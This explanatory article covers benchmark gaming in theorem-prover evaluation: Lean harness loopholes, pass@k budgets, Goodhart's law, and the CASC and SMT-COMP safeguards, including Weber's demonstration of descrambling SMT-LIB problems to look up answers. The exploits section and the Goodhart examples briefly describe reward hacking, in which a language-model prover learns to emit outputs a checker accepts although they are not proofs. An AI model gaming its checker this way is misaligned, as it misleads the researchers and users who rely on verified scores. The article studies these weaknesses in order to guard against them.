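# Metric gaming and benchmark overfitting in evaluating automated theorem provers

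## How theorem provers are scored and how a score can mislead

An automated theorem prover, or prover, is a program that searches for a proof of a given statement without human help. Mathematicians use provers to find proofs or fill gaps in them, and engineers use provers to show that a chip or a piece of software meets its specification. To compare provers, researchers count how many problems each one solves from a fixed collection, such as a public benchmark, the problem set of a yearly competition or a list of famous open questions. They use this count to estimate how well the prover would do on problems outside the collection, which nobody can measure directly.

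A prover's score can rise without any improvement in its ability. Metric gaming means raising a score this way, whether or not anyone intends it. Overfitting means fitting a prover to the problems it is tested on, so that its score overstates how well it does on others. People have reasons to care about the score. Pelletier and Sutcliffe, in *CASC*, a history of the main competition for one family of provers, report that good results were already affecting publications and grants by 1998, the competition's third year.

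### Three kinds of prover

First-order provers work in first-order logic, which uses "for all" and "there exists" to make statements about objects, their properties and functions on them. It can express most of algebra and set theory. The user supplies axioms and a conjecture. A typical prover negates the conjecture, turns everything into clauses (lists of alternatives joined by "or") and derives new clauses until it finds a contradiction, which shows that the conjecture follows from the axioms. The number of clauses grows quickly, so performance depends heavily on settings such as which clause to process next. In competitions, every prover gets the same hardware and a time limit per problem.

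Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers decide whether any values make a formula true, where the formula can involve integers, real numbers, arrays and the like. For example, no integers satisfy x > 3, y = x + 1 and y < 5 together, so a solver answers "unsatisfiable". To prove a claim, the user gives the solver the claim's negation. If no values satisfy the negation, the claim always holds. The solver usually outputs a single word, which competition organisers compare with the known answer when they have one.

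Language-model provers write proofs as text for a proof assistant, which is software that checks proofs written in a formal language. Most recent work uses the proof assistant Lean. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) explains that some of these provers write a whole proof at once, while others propose one step at a time and search through the resulting tree. A language model can make a mistake on any line, so researchers rely entirely on the check to tell whether a proof is correct. Developers often use the same check in reinforcement learning, where they let the model attempt many theorems and reward it when Lean accepts a proof. Training then maximises the same measure that researchers report.

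### From a problem to a score

Children learn in primary school that adding two whole numbers gives the same result in either order. A person first has to translate this fact into a formal statement in Lean's language. The following lines adapt an example from AXLE's *verify proof* page, which documents a proof-checking service.

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by sorry
```

`Nat` is Lean's type of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The part after the second colon is the claim. `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and the prover's task is to replace it:

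```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

This answer cites a lemma from Lean's library. The prover could also have written `by omega`, which calls an automatic procedure for linear arithmetic. `omega` is a tactic, a command that closes the current goal or reduces it to simpler ones. During elaboration, Lean expands the tactics into a complete proof with every step explicit. The kernel, a small core program, then checks that proof against the rules of Lean's logic.

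The harness is the software around the kernel that runs the prover's output, determines whether each problem counts as solved, and adds up the score. If a benchmark has 200 problems and the harness accepts proofs for 90 of them, the published score is 45%.

The kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, given whatever axioms the proof uses. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) presents evaluation as a five-stage pipeline and marks the kernel as the limit of what Lean guarantees. The kernel does not check whether the formal statement matches the original problem or what the harness does with the result.

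Subtraction shows how the translation can go wrong. On `Nat`, Lean's subtraction stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. The claim that a − b is never larger than a is false for integers, since b may be negative, but it becomes true and easy to prove if the translator uses `Nat`, so a prover would earn an undeserved point. The claim that (a − b) + b equals a is true for integers but false on `Nat`, where a = 2 and b = 3 give 3, so a prover could never earn the point. Both translations are misformalizations, which are formal statements that do not match the problem they stand for.

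A score can also mislead because the kernel checks a proof only given whatever axioms the proof uses. An axiom in Lean is a statement that the user asserts without proof. The *Axioms* chapter of the Lean Language Reference, the official manual, describes three that come with Lean, and ordinary mathematics uses them freely. But a file may add more, and the kernel will accept a proof that relies on them, even if one of them is false or is the theorem to be proved. `sorry` works the same way. Lean treats the gap as an assumption and normally prints a warning, so a harness that looks only for errors would accept the proof.

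A careful harness runs an axiom check, which lists the unproved assumptions behind the finished proof and rejects any outside a short permitted list, usually Lean's three standard axioms. This catches `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the answer without verifying it, because it leaves an extra axiom behind. The harness must also compare the theorem's statement with the original, because a prover's file might prove a theorem named `swap` that has the extra hypothesis a = b, or might redefine a term on which the statement depends. AXLE's documentation describes comparing the candidate file, including its definitions, with the original. In a proposal on the Lean community's chat forum, Rute (2025) asked for the same comparison and added that a checker should not rely on Lean's built-in command for listing axioms, because it is user-interface code and may have bugs.

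How much checking a harness needs depends on who wrote the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from possibly malicious ones, which are meant to mislead. A language model doesn't fit clearly into either category, because it may not intend anything, yet training that rewards accepted proofs can push it towards the outputs a cheat would write. The kernel is also software that can have bugs, and its reference version is written in C++. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) presented a second complete checker, written in Lean, that can verify all of Lean's main mathematics library but runs 20 to 50% slower than the C++ version. When separately written checkers agree on a proof, a bug in either one is less likely to have affected the result.

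### Counting attempts: pass@k

A language model can give a different answer each time it runs, so its score depends on how many attempts it gets. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is accepted. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) made pass@k standard for models that write code. The paper's model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

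Running exactly k attempts per problem and counting successes gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n of attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

before averaging over all problems. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n are all failures: the number of ways to pick k from the n − c failures, divided by the number of ways to pick k from everything. With 8 attempts of which 2 succeed, pass@4 comes to 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

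Estimating the success rate p of a single attempt as c/n and putting it into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a pass@k that is too low on average. For example, if an attempt succeeds half the time, the true pass@2 is 75%, but over many repetitions with n = 2 this estimate averages 62.5%, while the binomial formula averages 75%.

If each attempt independently succeeds with a known probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, a prover with 32 attempts has a 1 − 0.99^32 chance of solving the problem, or about 27.5%. With 8,192 attempts, a budget that some published results use, it is practically certain to solve it.

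| Chance per attempt | Solved within 32 attempts | Solved within 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27.5% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 3.2% | 99.97% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 56% |

Two provers with very different success rates per attempt can score the same at 8,192 attempts, and a single prover's score can change greatly between 32 and 8,192 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) names two assumptions behind the pass@k estimator, that the attempts are independent draws from the model and that the number of attempts sampled, n, is reasonably large compared with k. A prover that uses Lean's error messages to repair its last attempt violates the first assumption. Setting n equal to k strains the second, because the estimator then returns only 0 or 1 for each problem and the score becomes noisy again.

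A large k is still legitimate. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k describes the best of k answers as picked by an oracle that already has the tests, and a programmer usually has no such oracle. Someone using a Lean prover does, because the kernel can find the one valid proof among thousands of bad ones without human review. Pass@8192 is therefore a fair description of what a user can get from 8,192 attempts, but a poor basis for comparison with another prover's pass@32.

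### Goodhart's law

Economists met the general problem earlier. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, helped estimate how much money people in Britain would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it to argue for steering the economy with interest rates and dropping direct limits on lending. Within a couple of years, the relationship had broken down. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that similar equations were failing in most developed countries, and that the equation for the central bank's preferred measure of money almost always failed worst.

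Charles Goodhart turned the observation into a joke for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, lists his as the first reference to Goodhart's law. He originally wrote that a regular pattern in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase.

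Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split the law into four variants according to how the measure diverges from the goal. Their examples come mostly from policy and teaching; the examples below apply the variants to provers.

- Regressional: choosing the highest value of an imperfect measure also selects for luck. *A laboratory keeps the best-scoring of fifty near-identical versions of its prover, and the winner does worse on fresh problems.*
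- Extremal: at extreme values the measure enters territory where its old link to the goal no longer holds. *Once a prover has solved every sound problem on a benchmark, any further point must come from a faulty statement or a faulty checker.*
- Causal: somebody acts on the measure by a path that bypasses the goal. *Developers add the benchmark's published proofs to the training data, and the score rises with no gain in skill at finding proofs.*
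- Adversarial: another agent, with aims of its own, responds to the measure. *A prover that earns reward whenever the harness accepts its output learns to produce outputs that are accepted without being proofs.*

Whether a failure is causal or adversarial depends on who relies on the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters test scores. The failure is causal if the teacher relies on the scores and adversarial if a school authority does. Similarly, when a prover's developers distort its score, the failure is causal if they mislead only themselves and adversarial if they are entering someone else's competition.

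### Five routes from score to error

**Tuning on the test set.** A prover has dozens of settings, and its developers keep those that solve the most problems. If they choose settings on the same problems used for scoring, part of the gain is luck. For example, if a hundred settings each had an even chance of solving each of 244 problems, with independent results, the best would score about 58%, eight points above its real level. Pelletier and Sutcliffe report that in 1998 some competitors tuned their provers to solve as many problems as possible, within the competition's exact time limit, from the public library that supplied its problems. Part of such a gain may carry over to other problems, but only testing on them can show how much.

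**Contamination** is the presence of test problems or their proofs in a system's training data. It can happen unintentionally because language models train on enormous scrapes of public text and code. To avoid it, Chen and colleagues wrote all 164 of their problems by hand. They had found more than ten public repositories with solutions to problems from one programming-contest site. Lean benchmarks run the same risk once someone publishes solutions.

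**Misformalization** can raise or lower a score, as the subtraction examples showed. If a benchmark contains some statements that misformalization made easy and others that it made impossible, the effects may partly cancel, and the total score will look plausible even though individual verdicts are wrong.

**Exploits** are outputs that the harness counts as proofs although they do not prove even the formal statement. Examples include an undetected `sorry`, an unauthorized axiom and an undetected change to the theorem. A single exploit adds one false point to the score. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because it rewards the accepted output and the model then produces more like it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns reward in a way its designers did not intend.

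**Selective reporting** can make scores misleading even when the problems, proofs and checker are sound. A developer may publish its score at the largest budget beside a rival's score at a small one, or announce the famous problems it solved without saying how many it attempted. Even careful researchers struggle to compare budgets. On miniF2F, a widely used set of competition mathematics problems, Kim and Yun list their own prover at 59.2% with 64 complete proofs per problem and a tree-search system at 58.5% with a budget of 4 × 32 × 600 search expansions. They label the two kinds of budget separately, and there is no way to convert expansions into complete proofs. Researchers were reporting only their successes before language models existed. According to Pelletier and Sutcliffe, until the mid-1990s researchers evaluated their own provers and announced that a new technique could prove some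 particular theorem, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the technique was a real advance or just happened to suit that theorem.

### One proof, or a claim about ability

A valid proof of a correct statement settles that problem, even if the developers tuned the system for months on that one theorem, the model memorised the proof, or the prover failed 8,191 times first. But tuning, contamination and selective reporting make results on these problems a less reliable guide to performance on others. That matters to a company choosing a prover for next year's verification work, though not to a mathematician who needs only one lemma.

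Misformalization and exploits are worse in one respect, because they undermine the individual result. A proof of the wrong statement does not solve the original problem, and an exploit does not prove even the formal statement. Held-out problems, which developers could not see while building or tuning the system, test whether a score carries over to new problems. They do not expose a weak harness, which will accept a `sorry` on a new problem as readily as on an old one. Stricter checking rejects the `sorry` but cannot detect memorised proofs, because they are valid.

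Pelletier and Sutcliffe observe that nobody can draw a random sample of the theorems of first-order logic, because there are infinitely many and no agreed way to divide them into types. A random sample from a benchmark library supports a conclusion about the rest of that library, with a calculable margin of error. Extending that conclusion to the problems users will bring next year requires a judgement about how similar those problems are to the library, however careful and honest the evaluation.

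## Two solver competitions: new problems at CASC, disguised problems at SMT-COMP

### Named challenge problems and the TPTP library

Before 1993, researchers showed off their provers on named challenge problems such as Schubert's Steamroller, which Lenhart Schubert set in 1978. The puzzle involves wolves, foxes, birds, caterpillars, snails and grain, and states which animals are much smaller than others and what some of them like to eat. The prover has to show that some animal likes to eat a grain-eating animal.

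The Steamroller's difficulty depends on how the puzzle is written. In ordinary first-order logic, "x is a wolf" is another fact to reason about, and a prover wastes effort on combinations such as a snail in a wolf's place. In the mid-1980s Christoph Walther solved the puzzle with a prover that treated wolves, snails and the rest as types, which ruled out those combinations from the start. His result was a fair argument for types, but other researchers wrote the puzzle in other ways, so a claim to have solved the Steamroller meant little unless readers knew which version the prover had received.

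Geoff Sutcliffe and Christian Suttner released the first version of TPTP (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers) in 1993. They thought published results often failed to reflect what provers could do, because researchers tested on a few problems of their own choosing and copied different versions of the same problems from papers. TPTP gave each version of a problem a fixed name and a file that anyone could download.

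Even with a shared library, a developer can report only the problems that suit a new technique. Difficulty ratings help readers judge such reports. As Sutcliffe (2026) explains in *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)*, TPTP's ratings run from 0.00 (easy) to 1.00 (unsolved) and come from the stored results of many provers. A reader can therefore see whether most provers already solve the reported problems. But a problem's rating drops when provers improve on it, even if the improvement comes from tuning on that problem.

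### How CASC picks its problems

The CADE ATP System Competition, or CASC, began in 1996 and takes place at the field's main conference. *CADE-13 ATP System Competition* (Sutcliffe and Suttner, 1996) reports that the organisers of the first edition used only theorems, only the standard version of each problem and a single level of difficulty, and that they randomised the files. The 2026 edition, on 27 July in Lisbon, had 23 provers and four divisions: first-order theorems, first-order non-theorems, theorems that consist only of equations, and theorems in higher-order logic, which also allows statements about all functions or all properties.

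The CASC organisers take the problems from a new TPTP version and release that version only after the competition has started, so entrants cannot have seen its new problems. CASC's *The CADE ATP System Competition* describes this rule in the design of CASC-29, held in 2023. The organisers exclude problems designed to suit or defeat a particular prover or method, and they normally use only problems rated from 0.21 to 0.99. Most provers would solve easier problems and probably none would solve harder ones, so neither would help to separate the entrants. A program then draws at random from the eligible problems, using a seed from a panel of researchers who are not competing.

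Two rules constrain the draw. Under the first, the program favours new problems until they fill half of each category or run out, and then draws from old and new problems together. Sutcliffe gives "excessive tuning" towards the previous TPTP version as the reason, which Pelletier and Sutcliffe had reported from 1998. If few new problems are eligible, old ones can still make up most of a category.

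The second rule limits near-identical problems. TPTP comes with lists of problems that are very similar to one another. Suppose a category needs N problems and L of these lists each contain at least N/(L + 1) eligible ones. The program may then take at most

$$\frac{N}{L+1}$$

problems from each of the L lists. With 100 problems and four long lists, the limit is 20 per list, which leaves at least 20 places for everything else. Without a limit, someone who had contributed a thousand variants of one verification problem could fill much of a division with them, and a prover with one lucky setting for that family might win.

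The rating band has side effects. Developers can submit their provers before the event so that the results count towards the ratings. If an early entry solves a problem that no prover had solved, the problem's rating falls below 1.00 and it becomes eligible, so developers can add problems to the pool that only their own prover solves. The random draw reduces this advantage but does not remove it. The band also moves over time, because problems drop out once most provers can solve them, so a prover that solves 60% in 2026 is not necessarily equal to one that solved 60% ten years earlier. To show progress, the organisers rerun the previous year's winners and an old, unchanged version of Prover9 on the current problems.

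CASC also disguises its problems slightly. The organisers remove comments, shuffle the order of the formulas, swap the two sides of connectives such as "and", and reverse some implications and equations. Their stated purpose is fairness, since a prover's search can depend on the order of its input. The 2026 list of changes does not include renaming the symbols. A prover that had stored an old problem's symbol names could probably still recognise it, so CASC relies on new problems and its entry rules to prevent this.

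### What entrants may store

The entry rules require general-purpose techniques that their developers expect to work on unseen problems. Entrants may not store information about individual problems that might appear, or about their solutions, and may not choose a search strategy by recognising an individual problem. They may tune a prover with machine learning if the result is general enough not to specialise in particular problems, and they must describe the tuning. The panel can disqualify a prover it considers too specific.

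That leaves a grey area between learning from TPTP and memorising it. E, a long-standing entrant, groups problems into classes by simple features, such as the number of clauses, and has a schedule of strategies for each class, built from experiments on TPTP. This is acceptable because each class covers many problems. If each class held only one problem, the schedule would amount to the stored information that the rules forbid. Another entrant, Drodi, learns from proofs of TPTP problems which clauses to process first. It stores general features, such as how many arguments a symbol takes, but not the symbol's name. Drodi can therefore apply what it learned in one area of mathematics to another, and it can't identify a problem by its symbol names.

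Enforcement depends on openness and trust. Entrants hand over their source code, and after the event the organisers publish it with the programs that ran in the competition divisions. Anyone can then search the code for a table of answers. Sutcliffe notes that the organisers simply trust entrants to supply source that matches the program. The rules also discourage two easier ways to rank well: entering many similar variants of one prover, and entering a prover that mostly runs other people's provers without adding anything.

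CASC once took the opposite approach to tuning in its large-theory batch division, where the organisers supplied training problems in advance and let entrants tune their provers on them. The competition problems came from the same source as the training problems, and a prover received them as a batch. In the 2020 edition, each problem came in several versions, and a solution to any version counted. A prover could attempt the problems in any order and return to them any number of times. The design page for CASC-J11, held in 2022, still lists the batch division, but the 2026 edition has none.

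Unlike an ordinary CASC score, a batch score measures how well a prover does in an area it has been tuned for. Someone who has already formalised a thousand theorems in one area and wants help with the next hundred should use the existing theorems as training material, so a tuned prover is the right one to test for that person. The score is informative as long as the test problems are separate from the training problems, but it gives little guidance on how the prover would do in an area it hasn't been tuned for.

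### Soundness tests and proofs

A first-order prover can gain points by reporting proofs that do not exist, through a bug or on purpose. Before the competition, the organisers therefore test the provers in the theorem divisions on non-theorems, and the provers that look for counterexamples on theorems. A prover that reports a proof of a non-theorem is unsound, and its developers must repair it by a deadline or withdraw. After the event, the organisers run the provers on all of TPTP. If a prover turns out to be unsound before the competition report appears, they disqualify it unless someone can show that the fault did not affect its competition results.

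These tests can find a prover that is wrong often, or wrong on the kinds of problem in the test, but they would probably miss one that is wrong once in ten thousand problems. For individual answers, the organisers rely on the proofs. A prover must print a status line within the time limit, for example reporting that the conjecture is a theorem, followed by the proof or countermodel. The 2025 and 2026 editions of CASC count only problems solved with an acceptable solution when ranking provers.

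The panel decides what is acceptable, with help from GDV, a program that checks a proof's structure. Each formula needs a unique name, no formula may depend on itself, and the proof must start from formulas in the problem and end at the conjecture or at a contradiction. In 2026 Sutcliffe tightened the rules on individual steps. Each step must now list exactly the earlier formulas it uses, called its parents, and a prover that hands part of the work to an outside program should include that program's reasoning in the proof. The organisers also record the largest number of parents in any step. These rules target uninformative proofs, such as the extreme case where a prover lists all the axioms as parents of a single step that concludes the conjecture. Such a proof has the right form but gives a reader nothing to check.

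The published criteria cover syntax, structure and the size of the steps. They do not include a check that every conclusion follows from its parents. Lean's kernel does this check for Lean proofs, but first-order provers use many different calculi and have no common kernel that must check every proof.

To encourage such checking, the organisers added a companion competition for proof checkers, ProoVer, in 2026. Its problems are first-order, and each proof derives a contradiction from the negated conjecture. ProoVer's *Proof Structure* requires a checker to verify certain rules by itself, including Skolemization, which replaces "there is an x with this property" with a statement that gives such an x a new name. The result does not strictly follow from the earlier formula, because that formula does not contain the new name. The step is still safe, since it cannot make a consistent set of formulas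 contradictory, but a checker that only tests whether conclusions follow would reject it.

For most other steps, a ProoVer checker may call an external tool, such as another prover. This works when the steps are small. If one step covers most of the problem, the checker has to solve the problem again, and its verdict is only as reliable as the second prover. For now, ProoVer runs alongside CASC, and the CASC ranking criteria do not require a proof to pass a ProoVer checker.

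### SMT-COMP and its public problems

SMT-COMP, the yearly competition for SMT solvers, began in 2005 and takes all its problems from a public collection, the SMT Library. Weber, Conchon and colleagues report in *The SMT Competition 2015–2018* (2019) that the library grew from 1,352 problems in 2005 to 347,011 in 2018. Anyone can contribute, including the developers of competing solvers, who might submit problems that suit their own solvers. The organisers respond by publishing all eligible problems before the solver deadline and letting everyone tune their solvers on them, so that rivals have the same chance to prepare.

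SMT-COMP therefore accepts overfitting that CASC tries to limit. Its results show how well solvers do on a known collection of problems after their developers have had time to work on it. These results are useful to people with similar problems, and many problems in the collection come from software and hardware verification.

The organisers forbid solvers from looking up answers. In the main track, a solver only has to report "sat" (satisfiable) or "unsat" (unsatisfiable), and the library records the correct answer for most problems. The main track had 154,238 problems in 2015, so at one bit each, all the answers would fit in less than 20 kilobytes. A program that recognised each problem could get a perfect score without doing any logic, but it would be useless on new problems.

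To prevent recognition, the organisers scramble each problem before they give it to a solver. From 2011 they used a program by Alberto Griggio, which makes these changes:

1. It deletes comments, the recorded answer and anything else without logical effect, such as extra spaces.
2. It replaces the names in the file by x1, x2, x3 and so on, in the order in which it meets them.
3. It shuffles variables that the same quantifier introduces.
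4. It shuffles the arguments of operations such as addition, where order does not matter.
5. It reverses about half of the comparisons, so that a < b may become b > a.
6. It shuffles neighbouring declarations.
7. It shuffles neighbouring assertions, which are the conditions that the values must satisfy.

A random seed determines the shuffling and reversing. For example, take the unsatisfiable conditions from the introduction, x > 3, y = x + 1 and y < 5. In the library's language, without the header, they look like this:

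```
(declare-fun x () Int)
(declare-fun y () Int)
(assert (> x 3))
(assert (= y (+ x 1)))
(assert (< y 5))
(check-sat)
```

The scrambler might produce:

```
(declare-fun x2 () Int)
(declare-fun x1 () Int)
(assert (> 5 x2))
(assert (< 3 x1))
(assert (= x2 (+ 1 x1)))
(check-sat)
```

A search for the original text would now fail, although the two files are logically equivalent.

### How Weber undid the scrambling

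In 2016 Tjark Weber, one of the organisers, showed in *Scrambling and Descrambling SMT-LIB Benchmarks* that this disguise was almost worthless. He observed that a cheat can match a scrambled file to its original by bringing both to the same standard form, without reversing the scrambling.

Weber turned the scrambler into a normaliser by replacing every random choice with a fixed one. The normaliser sorts the items that the scrambler shuffles, and it writes every comparison in the same direction instead of reversing some at random. It also renames the variables in an original file to x1, x2 and so on, as the scrambler would, but keeps the names in a file that is already scrambled. In the example, both files reduce to the conditions 3 < x1, x2 < 5 and x2 = 1 + x1, in the same order. The method works because step 2 of the scrambler is predictable, so the variable that comes first in the library's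 file always becomes x1, whatever the seed.

Before running his cheating solver, Weber normalised all 154,238 main-track problems of 2015, computed a short fingerprint of each and stored it with the answer. The solver then normalised and fingerprinted each scrambled problem and looked up the answer. He ran it in the same computing environment as the competition, with the same limits and scrambler seed, though the solver never received the seed.

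The cheating solver answered every problem correctly and took at most 37 seconds on any of them. Weber compared it with a "virtual best solver", which takes the best result from any 2015 entrant on each problem. The virtual best solver reached the 40-minute time limit on 482 problems and needed 1,721,874 seconds in total, about 223 times the cheating solver's 7,729 seconds. The virtual best solver was faster on some problems, most of them very easy.

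The normaliser also revealed many duplicates in the library. Of the 196,375 problems with a single question each, 21,084 were exact copies of others, and one problem appeared 885 times under different names. When Weber counted problems with the same normal form as copies, the number rose to 30,799, or about 16%, and one problem had 1,499 versions. A solver that could solve that one problem might score hundreds of points for it. CASC guards against this distortion by limiting similar problems. Normalising also had a legitimate use, because for 119 problems with no recorded answer, Weber found a copy whose answer was already in the library.

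Weber had no reason to believe that anyone had cheated this way. Winners receive little beyond their colleagues' respect, which a cheat would soon lose, and most of the competing solvers are open source. His experiment shows that the scrambler did little to protect the results, which depended largely on the entrants' honesty.

### A stronger scrambler and the present rules

Weber proposed that the scrambler also permute the names at random after replacing them with x1, x2 and so on. The first variable in the file might then become x2 in one run and x517 in another. Because the normaliser's sorting depends on the names, which are now unpredictable, it puts the original and the scrambled file in different orders.

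He proved that matching files under this scheme is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks of points and lines are the same apart from the labels on the points. A file can be turned into a network by drawing a point for each variable and a tree for each assertion, then connecting each tree to the variables it uses. Two files are scrambled versions of each other exactly when their networks match. Conversely, any network can be turned into a file by declaring a true-or-false variable for each point and asserting v = w for each line between points v and w. A fast method for matching scrambled files in general would therefore give a fast method for graph isomorphism, and nobody knows one that runs in polynomial time.

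The theorem concerns the hardest cases, and ordinary problems may be much easier. Weber thought that matching might remain feasible for many or even all of the problems in the library. Scrambling leaves the number of variables, assertions and additions unchanged, because the organisers do not want to change how hard the problem is. A cheating solver could look up those counts first and would often have few candidates left. If all the candidates had the same answer, it would not need to find the right one.

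The extra step made scrambling 28% slower across the library and increased the time for the slowest file from 1,289 to 1,786 seconds. Weber considered this acceptable and expected the competition to adopt the step in 2016. *11th International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2016)*, that year's rulebook by Conchon, Déharbe and colleagues (2016), mentions only slight scrambling with a simple program and does not list a new scrambler among the main changes. *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, the 2026 rulebook by Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026), uses nearly the same words. Neither rulebook specifies the algorithm, so the rules alone do not show whether the organisers adopted Weber's step. The rules forbid solvers from relying on features that identify a known problem and treat any violation as cheating.

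The 2026 organisers choose the seed so that neither they nor the entrants can control it. Each team submits a number with its solver. The organisers sum these numbers and add one hundred times the opening value of a New York Stock Exchange index on the first trading day after the deadline, ignoring the decimals.

SMT-COMP has moved further from using new problems. In 2025 the organisers froze the library on 31 May and accepted final solvers until 27 June, so developers had about four weeks with the complete pool (Bobot, Déharbe and colleagues, 2025, *20th International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 the organisers draw from the previous year's release. Winterer and colleagues argue that this is fair because all participants have had the same exposure to the problems. They also reduced the number of problems, because the 2025 competition had used almost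 ten years of processor time. For a class of 40,000 problems, the limit fell from 20,000 to 4,400.

Until 2016, only problems with a known answer counted towards the ranking, which critics said rewarded solvers for imitating earlier ones. Since 2017, problems without a recorded answer have counted too. This change may have done more than the scrambler to prevent look-up, because the library has no answers to look up for these problems. In 2017 they included all 8,000 problems in a new division on data types, all of which had recorded answers by the next year's competition.

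Problems with unknown answers create a different weakness because the organisers cannot check the results directly. They accept a solver's answer as correct unless another solver contradicts it. If two solvers disagree, and neither has made a mistake on problems with known answers, the organisers drop the problem from the results. Weber and colleagues report 79 such disagreements in 2016, one in 2017 and none in 2018. These figures are reassuring only for problems that several solvers answered. When only one solver answers, a wrong "unsat" can earn a point because there is no other answer to compare it with.

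Some tracks of the competition require evidence. In the model-validation track, a solver that answers "sat" must also give values that satisfy the formula, and the organisers check them with a separate program. In another track, a solver must find a small subset of the formula's conditions that contradict each other, and the organisers confirm the contradiction by running other solvers on that subset. The main track, renamed the single-query track in 2019, still requires only a one-word answer.

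A developer can also rank highly at SMT-COMP by making a small change to someone else's strong solver. Under the 2026 rules, such a derived solver can win a division only if it beats the original by at least 10% on a score that combines the number of problems solved with the time taken. The team must also submit the derived solver's source code and a runnable copy of the original, so the organisers can measure the difference.

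### What novelty and disguise protect against

New problems protect against both look-up and tuning, at least where they differ from the old ones. Developers can't store the answer to a problem that nobody outside the organising team has seen, and settings that happened to suit the old problems will lose their advantage on new ones. But if a contributor submits more problems of a familiar type, provers tuned on that type gain an advantage, even if every file is new.

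Disguising problems stops solvers from looking up answers, but a solver tuned to a family of problems will still do well on a scrambled member of that family, because the scrambler is designed to preserve the difficulty. Scrambling can expose a narrower kind of overfitting, in which a solver does well only because of the order of the lines in a file. Researchers who work on solvers for purely true-or-false formulas usually evaluate them on existing problems and rarely guard against overfitting. *The Effect of Scrambling CNFs* (Biere and Heule, 2019) revived scrambling to make comparisons between these solvers more robust. Researchers who test language models rename identifiers for a similar reason.

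Both methods have drawbacks. New problems are scarce because somebody must find or write them every year, and once the organisers publish them, developers can tune their provers on them for the next event. CASC also runs live in about six hours. In that time, its 60 processors can complete 10,800 attempts if each takes the full 120 seconds, the lowest time limit allowed. The 23 provers share these attempts across four divisions, so each division gets perhaps a few hundred problems. If a prover solves 60% of 250 randomly drawn problems, the standard error is about three percentage points, so a small lead may be due to which problems were drawn. SMT-COMP has much less sampling error because it can reuse tens of thousands of old problems.

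The main drawback of disguising problems is that it adds noise to solving times. Weber wanted a scrambler that would not affect these times, but conceded that nobody can guarantee this, since even renaming variables can greatly change how long a solver takes. The scrambler can also fail. In *SMT-COMP 2015*, a message to participants that June, Weber (2015) reported faults that could produce invalid files when an inner variable had the same name as an outer one. The corrected scrambler gave different output in ten divisions, and the organisers had to rerun part of the competition.

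New problems also offer less protection if the organisers mix them with old ones and publish only a total score. Suppose half the problems in a CASC category are new. A prover that stores no proofs and solves 60% of each half scores 60%. A prover that has stored a proof of every old problem and solves only 40% of the new ones scores 70% and wins. CASC's ban on stored solutions and the publication of source code guard against this. Legitimate tuning can also inflate the total, though by less, and no rule forbids it. Separate scores for old and new problems would show the gap if the two halves were equally difficult. Sutcliffe's list of published measures covers speed, use of processor cores, the size of proof steps and how often a prover solves problems that others cannot, but it doesn't include separate scores for old and new problems.

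## Vampire's strategy schedules: how much of a tuned score carries over

CASC allows developers to tune a prover on TPTP as long as the result is general enough to work on new problems. Vampire, a first-order prover that has won CASC's main division year after year since 2002, relies heavily on such tuning, much of it in strategy schedules. A strategy is one complete set of prover settings, and a schedule is a fixed list of strategies that the prover tries in order, each for a set time. Developers pick the schedule that solves the most TPTP problems. *Regularization in Spider-Style Strategy Discovery and Schedule Construction* (Bártek, Chvalovský and Suda, 2024) measures how much of a tuned schedule's score carries over to other problems.

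### Why one strategy is not enough

According to *The Vampire Diary* (2025), an overview of the prover, Vampire has more than 200 options and behaves so chaotically that even experts often misjudge which settings suit a problem. A small change to the problem can send the search in a different direction. *Vampire Getting Noisy* (Suda, 2022) therefore treats the prover as a randomised algorithm, for which a single success is partly luck.

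Some strategy usually works quickly, though. Bártek and colleagues collected 1,096 strategies that between them solved 6,796 TPTP problems. For 94% of those problems, the fastest strategy needed no more than about a second. Vampire's default strategy solved only 4,264 problems with about two minutes for each. Since nobody knows beforehand which strategy will succeed, many short attempts with different strategies usually solve more problems than a single long one. The prover Gandalf won a CASC division this way in 1997.

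For many years Andrei Voronkov built Vampire's schedules with a program called Spider, and outsiders knew little about it until he explained it at a workshop in 2023. In the talk's abstract, *Spider*, he dates the first version to 2003 and calls the program key to Vampire's success in competitions. Other developers work on a similar scale. E's entry in CASC's *Entrants' System Descriptions* (2026) reports that about 1,615 strategies were evaluated on various versions of TPTP and that 420 of them were included in the prover.

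### Building a schedule

The Spider method first collects strategies and then combines them:

1. Pick a problem that no strategy in the collection solves, and try random settings until one works.
2. Vary the options of the successful strategy one at a time and keep the changes that make it solve that problem faster. Where the speed hardly differs, return to the default value.
3. Run the improved strategy on the whole library and record how long it takes to solve each problem.
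4. Repeat until the collection is large, then build the schedule greedily. At each turn, add the strategy and time limit that solve the most new problems per extra second, until the time budget runs out.

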